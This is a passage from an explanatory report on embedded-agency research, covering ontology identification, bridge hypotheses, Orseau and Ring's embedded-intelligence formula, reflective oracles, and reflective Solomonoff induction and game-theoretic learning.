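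That requires a way to find the things people care about in a model of the world. Soares uses the example of making diamond, a goal that seems as objective as possible. The score is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. But the agent's model of the world is a program, and nothing in its memory is labelled "carbon", so someone has to work out which patterns of bits stand for atoms. If the program simulates quantum mechanics, no part of it corresponds exactly to the atoms in a chemistry textbook, and the match will be convoluted and full of borderline cases. Soares calls this problem *ontology identification*. An ontology is a list of the kinds of things that exist, and the goal and the world-model use different lists.

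Demski and Garrabrant think the problem is normal for human values. Everything people value seems to exist only in high-level descriptions of the world, which include things like friends and houses, and people keep their values when their understanding of physics changes.

### What Cai sees

An agent needs a similar translation between a model of the world and its own observations, which the first section called a bridge hypothesis. The term comes from Rob Bensinger's 2013 post *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, which the agenda cites on the problem of naturalized induction. Bensinger based the post on ideas that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had discussed online.

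Bensinger's example is an imaginary agent called Cai. At every moment Cai experiences a row of four colours, each of them cyan, yellow or magenta. It has seen four rows so far:

1. cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta
2. cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow
3. cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta
4. cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow

Cai wants to predict the fifth colour. It assumes that its world is a cellular automaton, a grid of tiles that change together at each step according to fixed local rules. The grid is three by three, every tile is black, white or grey, and Cai is the black tile in the middle. The first four colours come from the tiles to its south, west, north and east.

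Two theories fit everything that Cai has seen. Theory A has the simpler bridge, in which black tiles always look cyan, white tiles yellow and grey tiles magenta. Its physics is rather complicated. Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but there are special rules for tiles caught between two others, and one of those rules has an exception. Theory B has simpler physics, in which grey and white neighbours swap and nothing else ever changes, but its bridge needs an exception because a grey tile to the north looks cyan instead of magenta. The theories lead to different predictions about what Cai will see later, so Cai has to decide how to weigh a simpler bridge against simpler physics.

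According to Bensinger, if an agent has no penalty for complicated bridge rules, it can believe that the whole universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule connecting each atom of the apricot to some elaborate experience. If it accepts only the simplest bridge rules, it will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own mental states. Programmers could avoid choosing how much complexity to allow by fixing one bridge rule in advance, but then the agent could not correct a mistake in the rule. The programmers are not certain how the agent's perceptions arise from physics, and its hardware may change later.

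Cai's calculations are much too complex to take place in one black tile, so either they happen somewhere outside the grid or the world is far more complicated than Cai supposes. To predict its own behaviour or what damage would do to it, Cai therefore also needs bridges between its experiences and the hardware that produces them.

Solomonoff induction combines the physics and the bridge. Bensinger's proposal separates them and lets the agent learn about both. Demski and Garrabrant are not sure this structure is right. They doubt that babies learn this way, and they compare the proposal to what the philosopher Thomas Nagel called the view from nowhere. Each hypothesis describes a world as if from outside, which is an odd starting point for an agent inside it.

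### A formula for an agent that its world computes

A formula for embedded agents already existed when MIRI drew up its agenda. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) combines Legg's measure of intelligence with Stuart Russell's *bounded optimality*, which looks for the best program that a given machine can run within its limits of time and memory. The paper then removes the separation between agent and environment in two steps. First, the agent's code and memory become part of the environment, which can read and rewrite them, but a separate device with unlimited computing power still runs the code. Second, the environment replaces that device and computes the agent itself.

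After this, the agent is just the contents of some region of the world. Write π₁ for its initial contents, πₜ for its contents at step t, and π₁:ₜ for the whole history up to then. The best agent is the initial program π₁, of at most a given length, that has the highest value V(π₁), where

V(π₁:ₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁:ₜ₋₁)·[γₜ·u(π₁:ₜ) + V(π₁:ₜ)]

and the sum runs over all possible contents πₜ. Here ρ is a probability distribution over what happens next, given the history. The function u gives every history a utility between 0 and 1, and the numbers γₜ, which add up to 1, determine how much each step counts. There are no separate actions or observations. The only free choice is the initial program, and after that the world takes its course.

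Orseau and Ring give the example of an agent in Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton. The initial program is a square of cells, and the utility is 1 for as long as a certain pattern in the square, the agent's "heart", stays intact. Moving patterns called gliders may come in from outside and destroy the heart. Suppose the utility at successive steps after the start is weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the heart of a passive square has a 1/2 chance under ρ of surviving each step, the square's value is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, or 1/3. A square that dodges gliders and has a 0.9 chance of surviving each step has a value of about 0.82. The formula selects the second square, whether or not anything in it represents gliders or hearts.

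This formula can express the Heating Up game because it gives a value to the program itself, as the world would run it, rather than to a list of actions. A program that tries billions of inputs leads to a hot processor and an empty box, while a program with the stored answer leads to ten prizes. Orseau and Ring also give self-reference no special treatment. The best program reasons about itself, if at all, exactly as much as doing so helps in its environment.

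A drawback of embedding is that once the environment can read the agent's code, no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments. For any agent, there is an environment that gives that agent no reward and all others the full reward. How agents rank so depends heavily on how likely one considers such environments, and therefore on ρ.

Soares objects that the formula requires a distribution, ρ, that already describes one's beliefs about the world. He therefore finds that it helps little with naturalized induction, the problem of what those beliefs should be. Orseau and Ring concede that they "greatly lack insight into ρ". They suggest a universal distribution like Solomonoff's, adjusted for what people already know, but then someone outside the system has to evaluate an uncomputable distribution to pick the program. Demski and Garrabrant also object to this, because the formula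 defines an agent's intelligence by reference to a superintelligent designer who looks at reality from outside. Once a designer has beliefs and a utility function, the formula does determine how to score a program, which Hutter's framework cannot do for the Heating Up game. But it gives an agent in the world no guidance on how to arrive at its own beliefs.

### What became of the programme

In the 2014 agenda, realistic world-models are one of four topics in the design of highly reliable agents. The others are decision theory, logical uncertainty, and *Vingean reflection*, which is reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself. Soares and Fallenstein saw the four as connected, and thought no one could properly state the problem of naturalized induction without a theory of logical uncertainty.

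Two years later, MIRI (2016) announced in its May newsletter that half of its team would work on a new machine learning programme, including ways to specify goals for advanced systems inspired by neural networks. In the August issue, MIRI (2016) confirmed that the other half would continue with the agent foundations agenda. It also promised news of a breakthrough in logical uncertainty related to earlier results by Scott Garrabrant.

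Demski and Garrabrant's 2019 survey reorganizes the old topics around a single idea, the embedded agent. Naturalized induction and logical uncertainty both come under "embedded world-models". Decision theory remains a separate topic, and Vingean reflection becomes part of "robust delegation", the problem of building or becoming a more capable successor that still pursues the original goals. A further topic, "subsystem alignment", concerns parts of an agent that work against the whole. The survey contains no formula of the kind Soares had asked for, and it presents naturalized induction as an unsolved problem. MIRI's website keeps a copy of Soares's report in a folder named "obsolete", but the report's questions remained open. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Filan interviewed a MIRI research associate about a later attempt to answer them, which is part of the infra-Bayesian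 theory discussed later in this report.

### Does an agent need a model of itself?

All this work is based on the assumption that an agent should have a world-model that includes itself. That assumption is open to doubt, because perhaps an agent can learn from experience to predict the outcomes it cares about without ever representing its own workings.

In a January 2015 email quoted on the page *self modeling and motivated value selection*, Fallenstein describes a related idea from Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin. Suppose an agent's average score rises noticeably each time it upgrades its hardware. A model of the world far too small to simulate the agent can still contain this pattern, so the agent can predict that another upgrade will raise its score again.

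The forum discussion *World-models containing self-models* contains a more detailed version of the dispute. In the opening post, a participant named Daniel suspects that self-modelling is not very hard for computable agents. He considers a system that learns which state and reward follow from each state and action, then plans by searching through sequences of actions. One action brings a fairly large reward but forces the system to do nothing for the rest of the episode. Suppose an episode has ten steps, ordinary actions earn 1 each, and the tempting action, available only on the first step, earns 4. The system expects to earn 4 and then 1 on each of the nine remaining steps, for a total of 13. It takes the tempting action every time and ends up with 4, when it could have had 10. More experience doesn't help, because its model includes the effects of each action but not the fact that it will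 be unable to choose later ones.

Daniel's remedy is to add a second model that predicts the next state from the current state alone, and so implicitly includes whatever the system tends to do in that state. The system uses the first model for the action it is considering and the second for everything afterwards. It now predicts that nothing more comes in after the tempting action, so it values that action at 4 and doesn't take it.

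A participant named Jessica replies that, as she understands it, the proposal is to learn to predict a property X directly instead of learning a whole model of a world that contains the agent. She grants that this isn't a bad way to predict X, but objects that it doesn't produce an integrated model. If something in the agent's source code affects X, the agent can't find this out until it has run that part of the code. For example, if the code contains a routine that first runs at step 1,000, records of the first 999 steps contain nothing about the routine, although the agent could learn about it by reading its own code.

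Daniel doubts Jessica's summary is accurate. He says he means a model of the world that contains a model of the agent, whether approximate or exact, so he is not defending the view that agents can do without self-models. He also agrees that evaluating such a model would take some theory of logical uncertainty. Jessica answers that a learned link from state to state still leaves the agent out, because it involves no reasoning about the agent's source code.

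Direct prediction seems good enough when the agent has plenty of experience to learn from, as in Hibbard's example of repeated upgrades. It is weakest when a mistake can't be undone or the situation is new. An agent that plays the Heating Up game hundreds of times will notice that long calculations are followed by empty boxes, but an agent with only one box has to predict how much a calculation would heat it up without ever having run that calculation.

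A character called Xia makes a related suggestion in the dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*. AIXI cannot conceive that damage to its body might corrupt its memory, so it may not avoid dropping an anvil on its own head. Xia proposes lowering its reward whenever it starts to lift the anvil, and doing the same for every other plausible danger, until it behaves just like an agent that understands its physical situation. This could work for anvils and volcanoes, but it depends on the trainers thinking of each danger in time. An agent also needs to know much more about its own hardware than what would destroy it.

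Late in the forum discussion, Jessica traces the remaining difficulty to the time limit from the previous section. An agent that runs many hypotheses takes far longer than any one of them is allowed to, so a hypothesis that describes the agent has to model the agent's computation without running it. Daniel suggests that the problem of self-models is really the problem of reasoning about computations too large to carry out, and Jessica agrees. Both think reflective oracles already solve much of the problem for agents with unlimited computing power, but Jessica sees no obvious counterpart for agents with limited power. With a reflective oracle, a weak agent can look up the probabilities of a smarter agent's actions, which no real agent can do.

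## How can an oracle answer questions about machines that consult it?

A deterministic oracle cannot settle every question about the programs that use it, so settling them all requires a stronger oracle, which has the same limit. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that avoids this regress. It answers questions about the machines that consult it and stays consistent because it may answer some of them at random.

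### What the oracle has to get right

The machines in question are programs that can toss coins, consult the oracle, and output 0 or 1. A query consists of a machine M, an input for M, and a threshold p, which is a fraction between 0 and 1. It asks whether M, running on that input with access to this same oracle, outputs 1 with probability above p. Suppose for now that M is certain to halt. An oracle is *reflective* if it follows two rules for every query:

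- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers "yes".
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers "no".

If the probability is exactly p, neither rule applies, and the oracle may answer "yes", "no", or either at random with any odds. For example, if M tosses two fair coins and outputs 1 only when both land heads, the oracle must answer "yes" at a threshold of 0.2 and "no" at 0.3, but may give either answer at 0.25. It makes a fresh random choice each time, so a machine that repeats a question may get a different answer. A table giving the probability of "yes" for every query therefore describes an oracle completely.

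M's behaviour may depend on the oracle's answers, including those about M. This makes the rules difficult to satisfy, because the table must be correct about machines whose behaviour depends on it.

### Machines that do the opposite

The hardest case seems to be a machine that contradicts whatever the oracle tells it:

1. Obtain the text of this machine.
2. Ask the oracle whether this machine outputs 1 with probability above 1/2.
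3. If the answer is "yes", output 0. If it is "no", output 1.

If the oracle answers "yes" with probability a, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If 1 − a were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer "yes" every time. Then a would be 1 and the machine would never output 1, which is a contradiction. If 1 − a were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer "no" every time, and the machine would always output 1, which is also a contradiction. So 1 − a must be exactly 1/2, and every reflective oracle answers this query "yes" or "no" with equal probability.

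The oracle may have to answer "yes" with a probability other than 1/2. Suppose the machine asks whether it outputs 1 with probability above 0.7, and again does the opposite. By the same reasoning, its probability of outputting 1, which is 1 − a, must be exactly 0.7, so the oracle answers "yes" with probability 0.3. A machine could also ask the original question twice and output 0 only if both answers are "yes". It then outputs 1 with probability 1 − a², which must equal 1/2, so the oracle answers "yes" about 71% of the time.

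A deterministic oracle cannot answer correctly in these cases because it can only set a to 0 or 1, and the contrary machine makes either choice wrong. If a can take any value in between, the machine's output probability changes continuously with a and equals the threshold at some point. The oracle then predicts the machine's probabilities correctly, but nobody can use it to predict which symbol the machine will output on a given run.

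A machine can also do what the oracle predicts, outputting 1 if the oracle answers "yes" to the question about 1/2 and 0 otherwise. It then outputs 1 with probability a, and the rules allow a to be 1, 0 or 1/2. The machine's code doesn't settle which prediction is correct, just as with an agent that does whatever it predicts it will do. Different reflective oracles give different answers, and each is right for a machine that consults that oracle.

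### Machines that never halt

Some machines can run forever without outputting anything. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle has to treat it as if it always halted, so in effect it divides the missing 0.3 between the outputs 1 and 0. The full definition requires a number q between 0.5 and 0.8 such that the oracle answers "yes" for every threshold below q and "no" for every threshold above it. If the machine always halts, q is its probability of outputting 1.

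A reflective oracle can turn a semimeasure, whose probabilities may add up to less than one, into an ordinary probability assignment. Wyeth and colleagues call the result its *completion*. Programs in Solomonoff's class that stop producing output can therefore stay in the class and still yield complete forecasts.

Completing a machine's probabilities does not reveal whether it halts. For example, a machine might run another program and output 1 if that program finishes. In that case q must be 1, but if the program never finishes, q can be anything from 0 to 1, including 1, so a "yes" from the oracle does not prove that the program finishes.

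### Finding a probability by asking

A single query only compares a probability q with a threshold, but a machine can find q to any accuracy by repeatedly halving the range in which q must lie. If q is 0.7, the answer is "yes" at 1/2, "no" at 3/4, "yes" at 5/8 and "yes" at 11/16, so after four queries q must be between 0.6875 and 0.75. After ten queries the range is less than 0.001 wide.

This search uses only the other machine's text and never runs the machine itself. The number of queries depends on the accuracy required, not on how long the other machine takes to compute its output. Two machines can therefore predict each other without the endless chain of simulations that made the self-simulating program described earlier fail.

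If a threshold equals q, the oracle may answer either way, but the search still converges to q. Suppose q is 1/2 and the first answer is "yes". The search moves to the range from 1/2 to 1, where every further answer is "no", and closes in on 1/2 from above. If the first answer is "no", the search closes in on 1/2 from below.

For the same reason, a more thorough search doesn't help a contrary machine. Suppose it uses ten queries to narrow down its probability of outputting 1, then outputs 0 if the final range lies above 1/2 and 1 if it lies below. The oracle can answer the first query at random, so that half the searches end just above 1/2 and half just below. The machine then outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's answers. It can learn that its probability is within 0.001 of 1/2, but not whether it is above or below, because it is exactly 1/2.

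Kusum points out that machines with a reflective oracle can use it to compute their completed forecasts to any accuracy.

### Why such an oracle exists

The existence proof looks for a *fixed point*, which is a table that stays the same when it is revised according to the rules. The first contrary machine illustrates this. Suppose we guess a value for a, the probability of "yes". If the guess is below 1/2, the machine outputs 1 more than half the time, so the rules require a to be 1. If the guess is above 1/2, they require a to be 0. If it is exactly 1/2, they allow any value. Plotting the allowed values against the guess gives a line that runs along the top, drops vertically at 1/2, and continues along the bottom. The diagonal, where the guess is itself an allowed value, crosses the vertical part at 1/2, so 1/2 is a fixed point. If the rules required a definite "yes" or "no" at equality,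 the line would have a gap there, the diagonal would pass through it, and there would be no fixed point.

The full proof applies this idea to all queries at once. Fallenstein and her co-authors use a table with two kinds of entries. One gives the probability of "yes" for each query, and the other gives a provisional probability of outputting 1 for each machine at each stage of its computation. The entry for a query has to be 1 if the machine's provisional probability is above the threshold, 0 if it is below, and anything from 0 to 1 if they are equal. The entry for a machine depends on what it does next:

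- If it takes an ordinary step, its entry equals the entry for the resulting stage.
- If it tosses a coin, its entry is the average of the entries for the two possible results.
- If it consults the oracle, its entry is a similar average, weighted by the probability of "yes" for that query.
- If it halts, its entry is the symbol it outputs, 0 or 1.

A theorem by Shizuo Kakutani, which Ky Fan extended to infinitely many dimensions, guarantees a fixed point if, roughly, there is always at least one allowed revision, any mixture of two allowed revisions is also allowed, and the graph has no gaps. These conditions hold because the oracle may randomize at equality. At a fixed point, all the entries agree with one another, and the query entries form a reflective oracle.

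The proof also shows why the oracle has freedom in its answers about machines that never halt. For these machines, each entry only has to match the next, and none has to match an actual output.

### Can a program approximate the oracle?

The fixed-point theorem shows that a suitable table exists but not how to find one. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answer probabilities.

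Their program lists all possible queries and fills in the table in stages. At stage k it has provisional entries for the first k queries, each a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. To check them, it runs the machines in those queries for k steps and adds up the probabilities of the outputs produced so far. It rejects the entries if these outputs already show that an answer breaks one of the rules. Otherwise it goes on to stage k + 1, where it adds a query and may adjust the old entries slightly. If no continuation passes the check, it goes back and tries different entries.

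The search never runs out of options, because a reflective oracle exists and its rounded answers pass every check. Each stage has only finitely many possible sets of entries, so the program can revise it only finitely often, and every entry eventually stops changing. But a contradiction at stage 1,000 can send the program back to stage 3, and the program cannot rule out this happening again.

Leike and his co-authors compare a program of this kind to an *anytime algorithm*, which a user can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer. They call their results purely theoretical but think practical methods might come from them. The search is far too slow for practical use. At stage 10 there are already about 10³⁰ possible sets of entries, and ten queries are far too few to describe an interesting agent. Even with a much faster search, an agent that stopped early would have no guarantee that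 its answers were close to correct.

No program can supply that guarantee, because no reflective oracle is computable. Suppose a program could calculate, to any requested accuracy, the probability that the oracle answers "yes" to a query. A machine could then run this program on the question of whether the machine itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and estimate the probability of a "yes" to within 1/3. The machine outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. It uses no coins and no oracle, so its output is always the same, and the oracle must answer either "yes" every time or "no" every time. The estimate is accurate enough to tell which, so the machine does the opposite of the oracle's answer. That contradicts the requirement that the oracle answer correctly when a machine's output is certain.

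The oracle's randomness prevents a machine from contradicting it only if the machine can't calculate the oracle's answer probabilities without querying it. Leike and colleagues use the same argument to prove that no machine can solve the halting problem with the help of an arbitrary reflective oracle. A machine that did so could also calculate the answer probabilities of the limit-computable oracle, and so could contradict it.

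### Agents that choose by asking

Reflective oracles were originally meant to describe agents whose world contains other agents. The game *matching pennies* shows why this is difficult. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that have each other's source code and can predict each other perfectly. If the first chooses heads, the second will predict this and choose tails. But the first will predict that in turn and choose tails as well, and so on, so no pair of definite choices is stable.

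Game theory resolves this by letting players randomize. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better on average by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability 1/2. But classical game theory has to start with a list of players, and it treats them differently from everything else in the world. In a physical world, players are ordinary objects, and an agent has to predict them the same way it predicts rocks and clouds.

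Fallenstein and colleagues therefore describe the world as a machine that may consult the oracle and that contains the agents as parts. An agent with two possible actions, 0 and 1, has to find out which has the higher expected utility on a scale from 0 to 1. It can't simply run the world machine, because the world may contain other agents that are trying to run it too. Instead it writes down, but does not run, a machine E that outputs 1 with probability

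(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2

where u₁ and u₀ are the expected utilities of the two actions. This is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is "yes" and action 0 if it is "no". For example, if action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, and the utilities are 1 and 0.75, then E outputs 1 with probability 0.375. The oracle answers "no", and the agent takes the $20. If both actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm. An agent with more than two actions can compare them in pairs.

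In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let winning have utility 1 and losing 0. If the second player chooses heads with probability h, the first player's expected utility is h for heads and 1 − h for tails, so the formula gives (h − (1 − h) + 1)/2 = h. If the first player chooses heads with probability g, the same calculation for the second player gives 1 − g. So the first player asks the oracle whether h is above 1/2, and the second asks whether 1 − g is.

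If h were above 1/2, the first player would always choose heads, so 1 − g would be 0 and the second player would never choose heads, which is a contradiction. If h were below 1/2, the first player would always choose tails and the second would always choose heads, which is also a contradiction. So h is 1/2, and similar reasoning shows that g is too. Both players randomize as the equilibrium requires, although neither has an instruction to toss a coin. The randomness comes from the oracle, which can randomize its answer when asked whether a probability of exactly 1/2 is above or below 1/2.

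Fallenstein and her co-authors prove that in every game of this kind, agents that choose by asking the oracle play a Nash equilibrium if the oracle answers their queries according to the rules. They also prove the converse, that for any Nash equilibrium of the game there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it.

The connection also provides a way to find an oracle's answers to a finite set of queries, provided that the machines in those queries ask only questions from the same set, and ask at most a fixed number of times. The method builds a game with one player for each query, who chooses "yes" or "no". A player who chooses "yes" receives the probability that the machine outputs 1, and a player who chooses "no" receives the threshold, so the better choice is always the correct answer. Additional players copy these choices to provide independent answers when a machine asks the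 same question more than once. Three queries with at most two calls per query lead to a game with 15 players. Any method for finding a Nash equilibrium of this game also finds the oracle's answers to the three queries, which is much more manageable than approximating the whole oracle.

The proof assumes that the agent has a machine that returns the outcome of each action it might take, including the one it won't take. It also assumes that this machine holds the other agents' choices fixed when the agent's own action changes. It therefore leaves open Soares's question of what it means to say that an embedded agent "could have done" something else. The agent can use the oracle to find out how the others will act, once someone has specified the agent's own alternatives.

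### Which oracle, and why the same one?

Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, but most interesting games have several. Suppose the two agents who meet in the corridor get past each other if both step to their own left or both step to their own right, and otherwise collide. This game has three equilibria: both step left, both step right, or each steps left with probability 1/2. In the third, they collide half the time because the oracle answers each agent independently. All three are consistent with the rules, and each corresponds to a different reflective oracle, so the choice of oracle determines how the agents coordinate.

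Many different reflective oracles are possible because an oracle can distribute the missing probability of a non-halting machine in any way. Wyeth and his co-authors use this to show that any probability assignment is computable with some reflective oracle. Many reflective oracles are therefore not even limit-computable.

One could choose an oracle by convention, such as the one Leike's search converges to when the queries and candidate entries come in a fixed order. But that order is unrelated to the game, and changing it could turn agents that always step left into agents that always step right. I also see no reason why agents that had not agreed on an order beforehand would choose the same order.

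Two agents that reason well can still collide if they use different oracles. Suppose the first agent consults an oracle under which both agents step left, and the second consults one under which both step right. Each asks its oracle about an agent that uses the same oracle and gets a correct answer, but the agent it meets uses a different one. The first steps left, the second steps right, and they collide.

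Wyeth and his co-authors consider the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for separate agents. Classical game theory has a similar gap, since it doesn't explain why players should expect one particular equilibrium. In rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each option a third of the time, but a player who has often seen an opponent choose rock might sensibly choose paper. Reflective oracles therefore did not create the problem, though this comparison doesn't solve it. Fallenstein and her co-authors do remove the special status of players, but the agreement between players that game theory had to assume is now part of the assumption that they all consult the same oracle.

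Wyeth and his co-authors offer some partial answers. People have roughly similar computing power, and they have to stop somewhere when they reason about each other's reasoning. A reflective oracle is one possible model of where they stop. More speculatively, members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind, might share something like an oracle. If everyone in a culture keeps to the left, that solves the corridor problem for them, but it doesn't help strangers from different cultures.

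The assumption is much easier to defend for a single agent that predicts itself and its surroundings, because the agent can use one oracle for both. The surroundings need not consult an oracle. Wyeth and his co-authors expect their results on learning to hold as long as some machine with access to the agent's oracle could generate what the agent observes.

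## Can agents with such an oracle learn worlds that contain agents like them?

Solomonoff's predictor cannot learn a world that uses its forecasts, because those forecasts are harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class. A reflective oracle removes this mismatch. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) describes a predictor whose hypotheses are all the machines that can toss coins and consult the oracle. Each machine reads the bits so far and outputs the next one.

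Some of these machines may run forever, so the predictor replaces each with a machine that always halts. The replacement searches for the original's completed probability q by repeated halving, as in the previous section, but tosses a coin at every query. On heads, it outputs the oracle's answer, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". On tails, it narrows the range and goes on to the next query. If q is 0.7, the answers begin "yes", "no", "yes", "yes". The replacement stops at the first query with probability 1/2, at the second with probability 1/4, and so on. It therefore outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, which is the binary expansion of 0.7.

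The predictor then produces its next symbol in three steps:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random, with shorter programs more likely.
2. Use the oracle to work out the probability this hypothesis gave to everything observed so far. Keep the hypothesis with that probability, and otherwise return to step 1.
3. Run the hypothesis on the observations and output the symbol it produces.

This has the same effect as Bayes' rule. In the lamp example from the first section, after three ticks with the lamp on, the procedure keeps "always on" every time it draws it, but keeps "fair coin" only one time in eight. The probability that it ends up with "always on" is therefore 8/9, the same weight that Bayes' rule gave.

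The predictor uses only coin flips, the oracle and the machines' source code, so it is itself a machine in the class. Any world that runs the predictor as a part is also in the class.

### A world that does what the predictor considers less likely

Every computable predictor fails in a world that always outputs the symbol to which the predictor gives the lower probability. Fallenstein and colleagues apply this test to their own predictor. The world queries the oracle on whether the predictor outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no".

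Suppose the hypothesis that describes this world has a weight of 0.3, and the other hypotheses together give a 1 a probability of 0.9. The forecast for a 1 is then at least 0.63 whatever the world does, so the oracle answers "yes" and the world outputs 0. The correct hypothesis gave this outcome a probability of 1, so its weight rises to about 0.81. Suppose the other hypotheses still give a 1 a probability of 0.9 at the next step. The forecast would now be above 1/2 if the world were certain to output 1, and below 1/2 if it were certain to output 0. Neither is consistent, so the oracle randomizes its answer to make the world output 1 with probability 0.41, which brings the forecast to exactly 1/2. As the correct hypothesis gains weight, the world's probability of outputting 1 also approaches 1/2.

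Fallenstein and colleagues state a theorem that the forecasts converge to the true probabilities in every world that a machine with the oracle can generate. The loss bound from the first section also limits the number of bad forecasts in the contrary world. Whenever the forecast there is not exactly 1/2, it is off by more than 1/2, because the world is certain to output the symbol to which the forecast gave the lower probability. If the world's description has a weight of 2⁻²⁰, this happens at most about 55 times on average in an infinite run. After that, the predictor still guesses the wrong symbol half the time, but no predictor could do better, because each symbol is then equally likely.

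The same construction gives a reflective version of AIXI, whose environments can contain other reflective AIXIs. Fallenstein and colleagues reported in 2015 that this agent roughly plays a Nash equilibrium once it has learned that it is in a world like this. Their argument requires a best strategy that a machine with the oracle can compute. Leike and colleagues write that the 2015 paper asserted without proof that such a strategy exists, and they proved it a year later. The Heating Up game remains outside reflective AIXI's framework, because the environments still receive only the agent's actions.

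### Rules that cover only part of a sequence

The theorem above assumes that some machine with the oracle generates everything the predictor sees. Many regularities cover only part of the data. Suppose every symbol in an even position repeats the one before it, while the symbols in odd positions follow no computable pattern, perhaps because an opponent chooses them. Kusum asks whether the reflective predictor learns to predict the symbols in even positions.

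The ordinary Solomonoff mixture can fail here. Kusum cites a proof by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, who used the mixture's own forecasts to choose the odd symbols. They arranged that, infinitely often, the mixture gives the correct even symbol a probability that stays clearly below 1, although the rule never fails. (They also proved that the mixture does learn such patterns if its forecasts are rescaled to add up to one.)

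The reflective predictor succeeds because its class contains a hybrid hypothesis that follows the rule in even positions and copies the predictor's own forecasts in odd ones. The hybrid belongs to the class because a machine with the oracle can compute those forecasts. It loses the same amount as the predictor in every odd position and nothing in the even ones. By dominance, the predictor's total loss exceeds the hybrid's by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program for the rule plus a constant. If that number is 20, the predictor loses at most 20 bits across all even positions, so it gives the correct symbol there a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times.

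Kusum's main theorem extends this to rules that only restrict a probability, such as "after two ones, the chance of another is between 0.6 and 0.8". At each step, take the distance from the forecast to the permitted range. The squares of these distances have an expected sum of at most

(K + C)·ln 2 / 2

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the bounds, and C is a constant. This holds in every world that obeys the bounds, even if no machine could generate the rest of it. When the upper and lower bounds coincide, the predictor learns the exact probability that the rule prescribes. Lattimore and his co-authors had asked whether their rescaled predictor also learns random rules of this kind, which Kusum leaves open. A rule that restricts some features of the world and leaves the rest unspecified is an *incomplete hypothesis*, and a later section describes agents that take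 such hypotheses as their starting point.

A similar argument shows that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence, in a slightly weakened sense. Each forecast in a chosen range gets a weight that falls gradually to zero at the edges of the range. If the total weight grows without limit, the weighted frequency of ones and the weighted average forecast become equal in the long run. If the forecasts in that range were persistently too low, for example, a hypothesis that copies the predictor but raises those forecasts a little would outperform it by a margin that grows without limit, which dominance rules out.

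This is compatible with Oakes's theorem, which concerns weather in which it rains on exactly those days when the forecast is 50% or less. Kusum's result implies that the reflective predictor's forecasts would approach 50% in such weather, some slightly above and some slightly below. It would still rain on every day with a forecast of 49.99% and on no day with a forecast of 50.01%. Oakes's test detects this error because it has a sharp boundary at 50%. A weight that changes gradually is almost the same for both forecasts, so their errors cancel. The difference between the two forecasts wouldn't matter for most purposes, so I think the weaker kind of calibration is the one worth having.

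Kusum also constructs an equally good predictor whose forecasts contain enough information to reconstruct every hypothesis in the class. The information is stored in the forecasts that follow unlikely beginnings. If a sequence begins with a certain number of ones and then a zero, the next forecast is 1/3 + p/3, where p is one of the stored probabilities. A sequence has only one first zero, so this changes at most one forecast in any run and adds at most 1.6 bits to the predictor's total loss. It is unknown whether the standard reflective predictor has the same property.

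### What players need to believe about each other

Learning is harder when the world contains other agents who are also learning. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a theorem about players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows his own payoffs, sees what the others do, uses Bayes' rule to predict what they will do and chooses the best strategy given those predictions. Play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they assign positive probability to the strategies the others actually follow.

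But each player's strategy is a best response to his beliefs. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a reasonably large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who believe that everyone uses a strategy from that class.

Kalai and Lehrer solved a small case with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The class contains a *grim trigger* strategy for each round number t. It cooperates until round t or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The class also contains the version that never defects first.

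A player who believes that the opponent's strategy is in this class has a best response in the class. After any defection, the opponent will defect forever, so the player's best response is to do the same. Until then, the player only has to decide when to defect first, and the class contains a strategy for every possible choice. For example, a patient player who is sure that the opponent will defect from round 10 should defect from round 9. Leike and colleagues note that two such players either cooperate forever or both end up defecting forever.

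Leike and colleagues also point out that adding a single strategy, *tit for tat*, to the class makes the solution fail. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Against it, a player who values each round half as much as the one before gets a total of 6 by always cooperating, 6 by always defecting, and about 6.67 by alternating between the two, starting with defection. The alternating strategy is not in the class, and adding it would require also adding the best responses to players who might be alternating.

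Allowing every strategy doesn't work either. There are uncountably many, so no prior can give each of them a positive probability.

### Two impossibility theorems

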